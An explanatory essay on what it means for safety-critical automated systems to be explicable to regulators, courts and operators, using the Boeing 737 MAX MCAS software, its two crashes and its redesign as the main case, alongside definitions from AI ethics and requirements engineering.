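# Explicability of Safety-Critical Automated Systems to Regulators, Courts and Operators

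## The Boeing 737 MAX flight software and the demand it prompted

Some engineers want automated systems to meet a requirement called explicability, which means that people who need to understand a system can get an explanation of how it works and find out who is accountable for it. The requirement matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the controls of an airliner or a radiotherapy machine. Many of the people who need to understand these systems did not build them, including the officials who approve them, the investigators and judges who deal with them after an accident, and the pilots and nurses who work with them.

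An algorithm is a step-by-step method for achieving a stated outcome, and people can discuss one without reading code. Code is the text, in a programming language, that makes a computer carry out the method. Engineers also write a specification of what the software must do and under what conditions. If the specification is wrong, code that follows it exactly can still cause an aircraft to crash. Before an airliner may carry passengers, its design must pass certification, in which the manufacturer shows a government regulator that the design meets the safety rules and the regulator formally agrees.

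By January 2020, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, and Boeing was rewriting the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. That month, the computer scientists Bergstra and Burgess (2020) briefly suggested in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* that the rewritten version might one day have to be explicable to people outside the project.

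### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to feel the same to a pilot as its predecessor, the 737 NG. But the MAX has larger engines, and to keep them clear of the ground Boeing placed them higher and farther forward, which changed how the aircraft behaves when its nose is high. Bergstra and Burgess quote an explanation from Chris Brady, who runs a reference website on the 737. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings generate their own lift. Because the housings sit ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, this lift tips the nose up a little further.

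A pilot would notice this through the control column. Raising the nose towards a stall, the point where the wing loses its lift, should take a firm pull, and US rules set a minimum force for that pull. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), which certifies American airliners, explained that without MCAS the column would feel lighter than the rules allow in some small regions of flight, such as the approach to a stall and hard manoeuvring. Airliners do not normally fly in these regions, but the rules still apply there, and Boeing chose to meet them with software.

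MCAS works through the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pivots to balance the aircraft in pitch. When MCAS tilts the stabiliser in the nose-down direction, a pilot who keeps pulling back feels a heavier column, which is the purpose the FAA describes. Other writers thought MCAS was meant to prevent stalls. Bergstra and Burgess name two analyses that took this view, but find Boeing's denial more plausible. The disagreement matters because the right way to combine the sensor readings depends on what MCAS is for.

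### How the original version worked

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), gives the fullest public description of the original logic. The sequence below follows that description and adds numbers from the FAA.

1. MCAS could act only while a pilot was flying by hand, with the autopilot off and the flaps fully up. (Flaps are the panels that pilots extend from the wings for takeoff and landing.)
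2. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage, and two flight control computers. Each computer took its reading from the vane on its own side. MCAS ran in only one computer at a time, and the computers swapped roles from one flight to the next. A single vane could therefore set MCAS off, whatever the other one showed.
3. When the reading passed a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The movement could reach 2.5 degrees at low speed, which takes about nine seconds. At higher speeds the stabiliser has more effect, so MCAS moved it less.
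4. Once the angle of attack fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabiliser back to where it had started.
5. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. Using them also reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again, starting from wherever it now stood.

The problem was the reset, which according to KNKT was based on an assumption that pilots would use the trim switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance. When the vane works, the loop ends by itself because pushing the nose down lowers the angle of attack, and the reading falls with it. When the vane wrongly reads high, the loop continues. Each use of the trim switches starts another five-second wait and another push, and if the pilot takes out less trim than MCAS put in, the difference accumulates.

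Boeing had also altered an older safeguard. On 737s, pulling the column back interrupts any stabiliser movement that would push the nose down. MCAS has to push the nose down while the pilot is pulling back, so Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could still stop the stabiliser motor with a pair of cutout switches beside the thrust levers, but they then had to turn a trim wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

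### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018 and crashed about twelve minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. The plane's two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed by about 21 degrees from the takeoff run to the end of the flight recording. The left vane was a replacement part that a repairer had miscalibrated, and nobody had caught the error.

KNKT set out the flight almost second by second. After the flaps came fully up for the second time, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in a little over five minutes. Each time the crew countered with the trim switches, often for five seconds or more, and kept the aircraft flyable. Then the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were mostly shorter, several only a second or two. Within a minute the trim indicator fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, where zero is full nose-down. The first officer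 was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

MCAS followed the same rules throughout, but in that last minute someone held a switch for a different length of time. Bergstra and Burgess point out that Boeing did not expect pilots even to know that MCAS existed. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed at their destination. After the crash, the FAA concluded from this that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the problem. It ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure and left the 737 MAX in service.

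Four months later, on March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019), all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after satellite data and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes.

The Ethiopian bureau did not publish its final findings until December 2022, in EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Its probable cause, which the aviation site Fear of Landing quotes in *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS based on false sensor data. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) agreed about the role of MCAS but not about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault, while the NTSB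 held that something, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and knocked it off. The NTSB also complained that the bureau had paid too little attention to what the crew did. The Indonesian investigators also gave MCAS a central role in the Lion Air crash, but they did not blame software alone. They listed nine contributing factors, as Molloy (2019) reported in *Lion Air Flight 610*.

### What Boeing changed

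In a 2019 statement on the Indonesian findings, Boeing said its redesigned MCAS would need both sensors to agree, would act only once on a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than a pilot could counter with the column. The version the FAA approved in November 2020 went beyond these changes.

| Original behaviour | Redesigned behaviour |
|---|---|
| One sensor could trigger MCAS. | The software compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight. |
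| MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot used the trim switches. | MCAS acts once for each high-angle event and resets only when the angle has dropped. |
| Each command moved the stabiliser a further step, so repeated commands added up. | MCAS stops while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. |
| A fault in one flight control computer could send the stabiliser the wrong way until a pilot stepped in. | Each computer checks the other's trim commands and can block faulty ones. |
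| The warning that the sensors disagree worked only on aircraft with an optional display. | The warning works on every 737 MAX. |

When the two sensors roughly agree, the software uses the middle value of their current readings and its own previous result, so a small flutter in one vane has little effect. Boeing also added or revised eight emergency procedures and rerouted some wiring. A panel of specialists who had not worked on the original certification reviewed the new design for the FAA and found it safe, according to the agency's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020).

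The software for the sensor warning clearly departed from its specification. Boeing's requirements called for the warning on every aircraft, but the delivered software tied it to an optional display that, by KNKT's account, about a fifth of airlines had chosen. Boeing found the mismatch in 2017 and scheduled the repair for 2020. MCAS itself seems to have had a different kind of fault. Bergstra and Burgess inferred from Boeing's announcements that the company saw the problem in the algorithm's design and not in the code, and they thought the press would have reported a simple coding error. If they are right, a line-by-line check of the MCAS code against its specification could have found nothing wrong.

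### What Bergstra and Burgess wrote

Jan Bergstra and Mark Burgess studied the case as outsiders, using only public information. They noted that the media had not reported any Boeing software engineer's view of events. They claimed expertise in software engineering, logic and Promise Theory, which describes a system as a set of agents that make promises to one another and judge whether others have kept theirs. They said they lacked expertise in aircraft engineering, piloting, airline management and writing safety-critical software, and had no experience with DO-178C, the standard that governs software in airliners.

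An earlier paper, *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2019), twice gives the condition for MCAS to act as flaps down, when it is flaps up. In the same passage, Bergstra and Burgess complain that they could find no single text explaining in any detail what MCAS was supposed to deliver. The complaint was too strong, because KNKT had published such a text two months before, with the correct flap condition, though it takes up only about two pages of a report of more than 300. Still, the error suggests that the algorithm was hard to understand from public sources, even for two computer scientists who set out to do so.

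In their January paper, Bergstra and Burgess look for software process flaws, which are faults in how people specified, classified, built or checked the software, rather than bugs in the code. They suggest four possible flaws. Boeing may have given MCAS an unsuitable safety classification. It may have applied too little of what it learned from a similar system on a military tanker. The goal of making one aircraft feel like another may have been too vague for existing software methods to handle. And Boeing may have done too little research to justify such large and long stabiliser movements. Bergstra and Burgess call all four speculation and give them no weight as proof.

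Bergstra and Burgess also doubted that Boeing could get the aircraft recertified as it proposed, with two sensors and no substantial new training. If a sensor failed, pilots would have to fly without MCAS for the rest of the flight, and they would need to practise that. Bergstra and Burgess wanted a third sensor, so that the other two could outvote a faulty one. Ten months later, the FAA accepted two sensors but required US airline pilots to complete special training before flying the aircraft, including time in a full flight simulator.

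The January paper takes up explicability in section 4.2.5, a three-sentence section near the end. It raises the possibility that the upgraded MCAS will in the long run have to be the product of responsible software engineering, a name for proposals that software should be judged by its effects on society as well as its technical quality. It takes explicability as a criterion for such engineering from a book chapter by the computer scientist Ina Schieferdecker, and this explicability must extend beyond the "narrow circle of software technicians" who work on the project. Bergstra and Burgess expect that thinking about how to remove software process flaws may help engineers produce explainable algorithms.

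They wrote little more about the requirement. A footnote covers how Schieferdecker defines software, and the concluding remarks list explicability to prospective customers among the aims that might constrain the design of the new MCAS. They did not claim that the requirement was in force, or that meeting it would have prevented either crash. They did not define explicability or propose a way to test whether an explanation had worked, and customers are the only specific audience they named. A page later, they even argued that a useful design goal for the new MCAS would be that pilots need not hear of it.

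## What explicability means

Bergstra and Burgess did not define explicability, but *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) already had. The paper came from a European project of the same name, in which twelve experts, chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, drew up ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). The paper divides explicability into intelligibility, which answers the question "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers the question "who is responsible for the way it works?"

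They were writing about AI, but neither question depends on how software came to behave as it does, so both also apply to the original MCAS, which was a short list of fixed rules. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) points out that engineers already ask for explanations of ordinary software because it has also become hard to follow.

### Why medical ethics needed a fifth principle

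Floridi and colleagues compared the 47 principles in six documents on AI, all published by other bodies, with the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people decide for themselves) and justice (treat people fairly). The four fitted AI surprisingly well, but they did not cover a demand made in all six documents, that people be able to understand how AI systems make decisions and to hold someone to account for them. The documents used different words for this, including "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility".

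Floridi and colleagues explained the gap by asking whether we are the patient or the doctor, and answered that with AI we could be either, depending on the circumstances and on who "we" are. A small number of people build a technology that changes the lives of almost everyone else, and often only experts can see how it works, if anyone can.

They also argued that the other four principles depend on explicability. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it is doing. They cannot sensibly hand a decision to a machine without knowing how it would act in their place. Justice after an accident means holding the right people accountable, which requires some understanding of why it happened. This makes explicability valuable mainly as a means to other things, and critics have used this point against it.

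A year later, Floridi and Cowls (2019) kept the definition in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* and added that a system should be intelligible both to non-experts, such as patients and business customers, and to experts, such as product designers and engineers. This division does not suit an airliner very well, since a certification official is an expert who did not design the product, and a pilot knows a great deal about flying but perhaps nothing about software.

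The 2018 article also recommended that individuals be able to get a clear and factual explanation of a decision, especially when something has gone wrong, and that courts have procedures for examining algorithmic decisions. Anyone harmed by an AI system should have a way to seek redress, it added, with accountability clearly assigned to people or organisations. On redress, Floridi and colleagues suggested learning from the aerospace industry, which they credited with a "proven system" for dealing with unwanted consequences. The article appeared on November 26, 2018, four weeks after the Lion Air crash. KNKT's long report on the crash was a good example of that system, but it came out the following year, after the second aircraft had crashed.

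### Two meanings of "responsible"

The accountability question is ambiguous. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes answerability (a duty to explain and justify what one did) from blameworthiness (being a fitting target for blame or resentment). On this account, the person responsible owes an answer first and faces blame only if the answer fails.

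Answerability seems the better reading for engineering. Suppose a regulator asks why the original MCAS relied on a single vane. A description of the logic would confirm that it did, but only the people who chose or approved the design could give the reasons. The regulator may also want those reasons years before any accident, when there is nothing to blame anyone for.

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who co-wrote the AI4People article, has defined accountability in much the same way, as a need to explain and justify one's decisions and actions. But *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes a wording in which the explanation goes to the people "with whom the system interacts", which suggests that the system itself might give it. Flight control software cannot justify its own design, so a person or an organisation has to provide the explanation. Floridi and colleagues also meant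 it to come from the people and organisations that develop and deploy the technology.

### The European guidelines

The principle soon reached European policy. The European Commission had asked 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, to write ethics guidelines for AI. *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) adopted all five principles. In a footnote, the group credited Floridi and colleagues with the word "explicability" and noted that most writers say "explainability". It used the less common word to cover both transparency and accountability. The draft stated that explicability requires accountability measures and that individuals may ask developers for evidence of the parameters and instructions behind a decision.

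The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group presented the final version on April 8, 2019. The new paragraph on the principle, reproduced on a reference page titled *Explicability*, calls for transparent processes and open communication about a system's capabilities and purpose. It also calls for decisions to be explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people they affect directly or indirectly, because those people could not otherwise contest them properly. The paragraph does not mention accountability, which the guidelines cover under a separate requirement that includes audits and redress.

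The group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such "black box" systems, it said that other measures may be required instead, such as traceability, auditability and clear communication about the system's capabilities, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

After an accident, these fallback measures would give investigators a log of which sensor reading came before which command. Auditors could check the data and the design process, and operators would have a statement of the system's limits. But all three groups might still not know how the system works, so a system could satisfy the European wording without being intelligible in Floridi's sense. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) takes the stricter view that explicability requires reasoning people can inspect, and that a summary produced afterwards is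 not enough. The original MCAS would not have needed the fallback measures, since its rules were short enough to write out. The disagreement matters for learned controllers, control programs whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that engineers wrote.

According to the last sentence of the paragraph, the degree of explicability needed depends on the context and on how severe the consequences would be if the output were wrong. The draft had contrasted software that recommends songs with software that recommends a critical medical treatment. By this rule, safety-critical systems need the most explaining. But somebody has to judge the severity first, and a manufacturer that underestimates it will also underestimate how much it needs to explain. Bergstra and Burgess suspected that Boeing had misjudged the severity for MCAS.

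### Neighbouring terms

Writers use several similar words, sometimes inconsistently. The table gives a common meaning for each, with an example of what it would have involved for MCAS.

| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Somebody releases information about the system. | Boeing publishes the MCAS code. |
| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the system, its data and the purposes behind it. | Boeing opens its design records and states why it added MCAS. |
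| Traceability | People can follow a decision back to its inputs, and code back to the requirement it serves. | An investigator follows a nose-down command back to one vane. |
| Interpretability | A person can make sense of what the system does. | An engineer reads the rules and works out when MCAS will act again. |
| Explainability | Somebody can give a particular audience an explanation that it understands. | A pilot learns why the stabiliser keeps moving. |
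| Explicability | The audience can get that explanation and can also find out who is accountable. | The pilot also learns who at Boeing answers for the design. |

The distinction between interpretability and explainability is especially unclear. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021), a review of 229 papers, notes that some writers treat the two as synonyms and others do not. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines interpretability as a system's ability to provide meaning in understandable terms, and explainability as its ability to provide information that helps a human understand it. It would be hard to write a different test for each definition. According to a summary by PANELFIT, the European guidelines use "transparency" as an umbrella term for traceability, explainability and communication.

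Traceability is easier to define, and the 737 MAX shows its use and its limits. Anyone tracing the code for the sensor-disagreement warning back to its requirement could have seen that the two did not match. But if the fault in MCAS itself lay in the algorithm's design, every line of its code could have been traceable, and a pilot or an official still would not have learned from the tracing that the design was dangerous.

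### The meaning in robot planning

Robot planning researchers use "explicable" in a different sense. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines explicability as how close a robot's plan comes to what an observer expects, given a goal that the observer knows. In one example, a robot has to cross a grid, and the explicable plan goes straight to the goal. A longer route might be better because the robot's arm sticks out and could hit a wall, but an observer who does not know about the arm would find the detour inexplicable.

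A plan can be explicable in this sense without anyone explaining it. Chakraborti and colleagues also distinguish explicability from predictability, since an observer may find several plans equally reasonable and be unable to tell which one the robot will follow.

When its sensor worked, MCAS was nearly explicable in the robot planners' sense, because a pilot who noticed nothing odd in the control column had no reason to ask about it. Bergstra and Burgess used similar reasoning when they proposed that pilots did not need to be told about the new version. Once the sensor failed, the aircraft stopped behaving as its pilots expected, and the Lion Air crew had never received an explanation to rely on.

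### Explainable to whom, and about what

Floridi's question "how does it work?" does not specify who is asking or which part of the system they are asking about. Researchers in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with deciding and writing down what a system must do, have tried to specify both. They need a definition that someone can check a product against.

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, argued that to call a system explainable, one must say what is to be explained and to which group. Their example is a car's navigation system that takes the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction, leaving the driver wondering why. The system has received a radio message about an accident ahead and recorded it in its message log. An engineer could understand the log, but an ordinary driver could not. A small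 accident symbol on the map would give the driver the same relevant information in a form that explains the route.

Bohlender and Köhl gave their definition in two steps:

1. Something is an explanation of an aspect of a system, for a particular group, if and only if taking it in makes any representative member of the group understand that aspect.
2. A system is explainable to the group, with respect to that aspect, if and only if some means exists that can produce such an explanation.

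The means of explanation can be the system itself, another system or a human expert. A printed manual counts as an explanation. Bohlender and Köhl added that a faithful explanation must not misrepresent the system, and that it is not enough for people to feel that they have understood. They mentioned "drastic operating errors" as one harm of keeping users uninformed, citing a news report on the Lion Air crash.

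They left the circumstances in which people receive an explanation to future work, but Chazette and colleagues included them. After their review, they held a workshop with philosophers and psychologists and arrived at this definition: a system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A, in a context C, if and only if there is an explainer E who, by giving some information I, enables A to understand X in C. The aspect might be the system's reasoning, intentions, behaviour or performance, among other things. The context includes the task, the surroundings, the stakes and the time available.

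Context makes a large difference in the case of MCAS. If the aspect to be explained is the five-second reset, KNKT's two pages explain it well enough to an investigator at a desk, but a pilot pulling on a heavy control column, with five seconds before MCAS pushes the nose down again, cannot use them. Leue and colleagues distinguish explanations given before, during and after the event. A pilot needs most of the explanation before the flight, in training, and perhaps a very short reminder during it.

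Who counts as representative also matters. Bohlender and Köhl used the phrase so that one driver who cannot read maps would not spoil an explanation that works for drivers in general. But somebody has to decide what a typical member of the group knows and can do. The FAA made such a judgement after the Lion Air crash, when it took one crew's success as a sign of what an average crew could work out.

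These definitions cover only intelligibility. Chazette and colleagues list accountability as a separate quality, which explanations can improve but do not guarantee. Adding Floridi's second question gives roughly this definition: a system is explicable to an audience, with respect to some aspect and in some context, if a typical member of that audience can get an accurate explanation that lets them understand the aspect, and can find out who must answer for it.

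### Three invented cases

An infusion pump is a machine that feeds drugs into a patient's vein. If its maker published all of the pump's source code but no outsider could follow it, the disclosure would help a nurse or a judge no more than the navigation system's message log helped the driver. The code alone would not make the pump explicable to them. The maker's engineers could still make the pump explainable by writing an explanation that nurses understand, but outsiders would have to take it on trust because they could not compare it with the code. Publishing the code would start to be useful if a court found an expert able to learn it.

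Now suppose the pump has a simple safety rule. According to the manual, the pump stops when its sensor detects air in the tube, and every nurse understands this. The manual leaves out that a wet sensor always reports no air, so the pump keeps running. This case is harder because nothing in the manual is false. Under the relational definition, the pump is explainable to nurses with respect to what it does when the sensor works, but not what it does when the sensor fails.

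An explanation could meet a fairly strict definition and still have this omission. Leue and colleagues want the definition to require that an explanation consist of "provably correct" information and measurably improve understanding. They mention completeness as a property of good content but leave it out of the definition. The sentence in the manual is correct, and nurses would score well on a quiz about it. The quiz would expose the gap only if someone thought to ask what happens when the sensor is wet. So whoever writes the requirement for a safety-critical system has to name the failures among the aspects that need explaining. A one-sentence account of the original MCAS could have had the same defect if it gave the normal trigger but left out the effect of a faulty vane.

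The third case is a railway level crossing whose barriers come down twenty seconds after a train passes a sensor. Drivers, railway staff and the local police all know this rule, and know that a long lorry sometimes cannot get clear in time. The firm that chose the twenty-second delay closed years ago. The railway says it bought an approved product, and the regulator says it approved only the electrical equipment.

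The crossing is fully explainable by the definitions of Bohlender and Köhl and of Chazette and colleagues. It would also do well under the European paragraph on explicability, because its failing would come under the separate requirement of accountability. Floridi and colleagues would not call it explicable, because their second question has no answer. Answering that question would take someone who has to justify the twenty-second delay or change it. An insurer made to pay after a collision would not be enough, since the insurer could not say why the delay is twenty seconds.

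## Which part of an automated system has to be explained

Anyone who writes an explicability requirement has to choose which aspects of the system it covers. A control program has at least five: its purpose, its algorithm, its specification, its code and its individual decisions. Suppose somebody asks why the stabiliser on Lion Air flight 610 tilted nose-down. The answers below are all accurate, but they explain different aspects of the system.

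| What the answer explains | The answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Boeing wanted the control column to feel heavier at high angles of attack, because US rules set a minimum force. |
| Algorithm | When the angle-of-attack reading passes a threshold, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS tilts the stabiliser nose-down. |
| Specification | The threshold varies with speed in a stated way. The stabiliser moves at 0.27 degrees per second and stops at a stated limit, which is 2.5 degrees at low speed. |
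| Code | Certain instructions in one flight control computer compared two stored numbers and sent a signal to the trim motor. |
| Single decision | The left vane was reading about 21 degrees too high, and the computer in charge took its reading from that vane. |

A specification differs from an algorithm mostly in having more detail. The FAA's public summary of the redesigned MCAS gives the 5.5-degree limit on disagreement between the vanes, but not how long a disagreement must last before MCAS shuts down. Readers can follow the algorithm from the summary, but a programmer could not build the software from it. The summary also gives the reason for the limit, which probably would not appear in the code even though the number would. The two vanes sit on opposite sides of the fuselage, so they read slightly differently even when both work, and Boeing chose a threshold wide enough to allow for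 that.

A fault can be a mismatch between any two of these levels. Boeing's code for the sensor-disagreement warning did not match its specification, which someone who understood both could have seen. MCAS itself may have followed its specification exactly but served its purpose badly, a kind of fault that nobody could find by studying the code alone.

A person can also know every step of an algorithm and still not understand what the steps are for. The redesigned MCAS, for example, takes the middle value of the two vane readings and its own previous result, which starts at zero. If the left vane holds steady at 4 degrees while the right one alternates between 3 and 6, the results are 3, 4, 4, 4 and so on, whereas a plain average would alternate between 3.5 and 5. Boeing added this step in case a fault made one reading oscillate without being detected, a purpose few people would guess from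 the rule alone.

### Why Bergstra and Burgess talk about algorithms

In computer science, "algorithm" usually refers to a fairly detailed outline that a programmer can turn directly into code. In their 2019 paper, Bergstra and Burgess noticed that the public instead says "the algorithm" to discuss a piece of software without claiming to know its technical details.

A month later, Bergstra and Burgess built this usage into their definition. They begin with the usual stepwise method, which somebody must be able to write down as a finite sequence of instructions, although a computer may repeat some of them any number of times. MCAS fits this well, since it ran through the same few steps 21 times on the Lion Air flight. But they also use the word for the method as a black box, which makes certain promises to the outside world and whose details are hidden. People who are not software specialists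 can then debate it, assuming that it keeps its promises.

This idea is useful because people can discuss many important questions about MCAS without seeing the code. A member of the public can ask whether software should push the nose down again after a pilot has just corrected it, or whether it should rely on a single vane. But the assumption that an algorithm does what it is supposed to do can be false. Anyone who relied on Boeing's requirements to debate the sensor-disagreement warning would have believed that it worked on every 737 MAX, when at most airlines it did not.

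People debating a black box also need to know what it is supposed to do, and Bergstra and Burgess struggled to find this out for MCAS. They complained that no text explained what it was supposed to deliver. This was unfair about its steps, which the Indonesian investigators had published, but fairer about its purpose. Their best explanation was that moving the stabiliser made the column feel heavier, as a pilot would expect on the older aircraft, and also turned the nose down, which might reduce the angle of attack sooner. They could not find out why MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, and guessed that an autopilot does not need the controls to feel familiar.

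Bergstra and Burgess also tried to work out the purpose of the 737 MAX's system from the similar one on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker. They thought it implausible that the tanker's version existed only to imitate the feel of another aircraft, but could not determine what else it was for, or which of its aims Boeing had carried over to the 737 MAX. Without that information, it is hard to criticise the engineers fairly. Bergstra and Burgess took this point from the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, who argued that even if new software fixed the aircraft, it would not follow that the original software engineers had made mistakes.

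### The pilot-experience equation

If the purpose of MCAS was to make the new aircraft feel like the old one, one can write it as an equation. In slightly simplified notation, the version in the January paper by Bergstra and Burgess is:

737 NG ≡ (737 MAX without MCAS) + X

The sign ≡ means that a pilot cannot tell the two sides apart. X is an unknown piece of software, and Boeing in effect claimed that MCAS solved the equation.

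Bergstra and Burgess doubted that anyone could show this. Nobody had a formal definition of "feels the same to a pilot", and they knew of no research close to producing one. Different pilots might also judge the same aircraft differently. Nobody knew in advance whether a solution existed, and there might be several. The DO-178C standard would not help much, because following a careful process does not turn a vague goal into one that engineers can check. They concluded that software engineers should have refused the assignment.

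In their earlier paper, Bergstra and Burgess also ask, as a mathematical curiosity, whether any software could turn the bare 737 MAX into an aircraft that a regulator would certify as the same type as the 737 NG. They observe that this question is decidable in principle, meaning that a mechanical procedure could settle it. The number of possible behaviours is finite because an airframe flies for a limited number of hours and the software need only recalculate its outputs every millisecond or so. But that number is enormous, and the procedure would still need a way to judge whether each behaviour was acceptable.

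But refusing the assignment seems too strong, because engineers often replace a vague goal with a measurable one. They could agree on a list of speeds, weights and manoeuvres, and require the column force in the new aircraft to stay within, say, 10 percent of the force in the old one. Test pilots could check that. The US rules on column force, which the FAA gives as the reason for MCAS, are also much easier to test than a pilot's overall impression. Pilots notice more than column force, so meeting these rules would not solve the equation, and someone would have to explain why the narrower goal was good enough.

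Any such list would also have to include broken sensors. The two sides of the equation might have matched closely when both vanes worked, but they were nothing alike when one vane read too high, because a 737 NG has no MCAS to push its nose down. The redesigned version also breaks the equation, but less severely. When the vanes disagree, MCAS shuts down, and the pilots fly without X until they land.

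### Was MCAS an anti-stall system?

The other possible purpose of MCAS was to prevent the aircraft from stalling, but Boeing denied that this was its purpose. Bergstra and Burgess first remarked that readers might suspect the denial was deceptive, since software that counters the aerodynamic effect of new engines would almost certainly affect stalling. They nevertheless treated the denial as central to the affair, and thought public trust in Boeing might collapse if the company ever withdrew it.

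In January, Bergstra and Burgess changed their assessment of the claim that MCAS was not an anti-stall system from "very plausible" to "true", based on the redesign. A bird can easily break a vane during takeoff, and the new MCAS would then be off for the rest of the flight. They reasoned that Boeing's engineers would not have allowed this if the engineers were relying on MCAS to prevent stalls.

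Neither of their papers cites the contrary evidence in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review panel, made up of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, had access to Boeing's certification records. It found that the purpose of MCAS had changed during development. Boeing first wanted it mainly for handling at high speed, as in a tightening turn. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable with only the older speed trim software, which moves the stabiliser as airspeed changes.

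The panel could not completely rule out that MCAS, together with related functions, acted as a stall protection system. The answer depended on how the aircraft would stall without them, and the test evidence was incomplete. During the panel's review, Boeing flew tightening turns of up to about twice the normal force of gravity with the speed trim system (which includes MCAS) switched off, and found nothing unsafe. But in the certification tests of stalls with the system off, pilots had stopped one second after the stall warning, without continuing into a full stall. The classification mattered because, as the panel noted, a stall identification system that a single failure could trigger would not meet accepted FAA guidance.

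The description of MCAS that Southwest Airlines gave its pilots after the Lion Air crash fell somewhere in between. According to The Air Current's *What is the Boeing 737 Max Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System?*, Southwest told them that MCAS improved the aircraft's pitch behaviour in steep turns and in flaps-up flight at speeds "approaching stall". It added that the system's "sole function is to trim the stabilizer nose down", which explains what MCAS does to the tail but not why it does so.

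Separating what Boeing intended from what the software did, as Bergstra and Burgess do, can partly reconcile these accounts. Boeing may have added MCAS only to meet the rules on handling, as the FAA also concluded in 2020. But MCAS could still give some protection against stalls, because a heavier column makes it harder for a pilot to pull the aircraft into one by accident. How much protection it gives depends on how the aircraft behaves without MCAS, which is why the panel wanted the FAA to examine that behaviour.

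### How the purpose changes the sensor rule

The dispute directly affects the algorithm, because the best way to combine two vanes depends on whether it is worse for a vane to indicate danger when there is none or to miss a real danger. Both errors have happened in other aircraft. AOPA's *Mentor Matters*, an article for pilots, describes stuck vanes that set off a false stall warning just after takeoff, and a vane stuck at a low angle that let a jet stall with no warning.

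Bergstra and Burgess show this with a simple calculation. The angle of attack is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where values above a threshold *a* are dangerous. A working sensor always gives the true value. Each sensor has a probability *f* of being defective, independently of the other, and a defective sensor gives a random number between 0 and 1. The illustrative values used here are *f* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.8.

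1. **One sensor.** A false alarm needs a defective sensor and a random reading above 0.8. The probability is *f*(1 − *a*) = 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. A missed danger needs a defective sensor and a reading of 0.8 or less, so its probability is *fa* = 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.
2. **Both sensors must show danger.** A false alarm now needs two false readings at once, which gives 0.002² = 0.000004. But the system misses a danger if either sensor misses it. Each catches it with probability 0.992, and both do so with probability 0.992² = 0.984064, which leaves 0.015936.
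3. **Either sensor is enough.** Both sensors stay quiet in safe flight with probability 0.998² = 0.996004, so the probability of a false alarm is 0.003996. A missed danger needs both sensors to miss it, which gives 0.008² = 0.000064.
4. **Any disagreement shuts the system down.** A random reading has essentially no chance of matching the other sensor exactly, so one defective sensor is enough to shut the system down. There are no false alarms. The system misses a danger whenever at least one sensor is defective, with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199.

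| Rule | False alarm when the angle is safe | Missed danger when the angle is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Both must show danger | 0.000004 | 0.015936 |
| Either is enough | 0.003996 | 0.000064 |
| Shut down on any disagreement | 0 | 0.0199 |

The appendix to the January paper contains algebra errors in its formulas for how often two sensors miss a danger. Its final expressions would give about 0.0254 when both sensors must show danger and 0.000016 when either one is enough. The first figure would wrongly suggest that requiring both sensors to show danger misses more dangers than shutting down whenever they disagree, when in fact it misses fewer.

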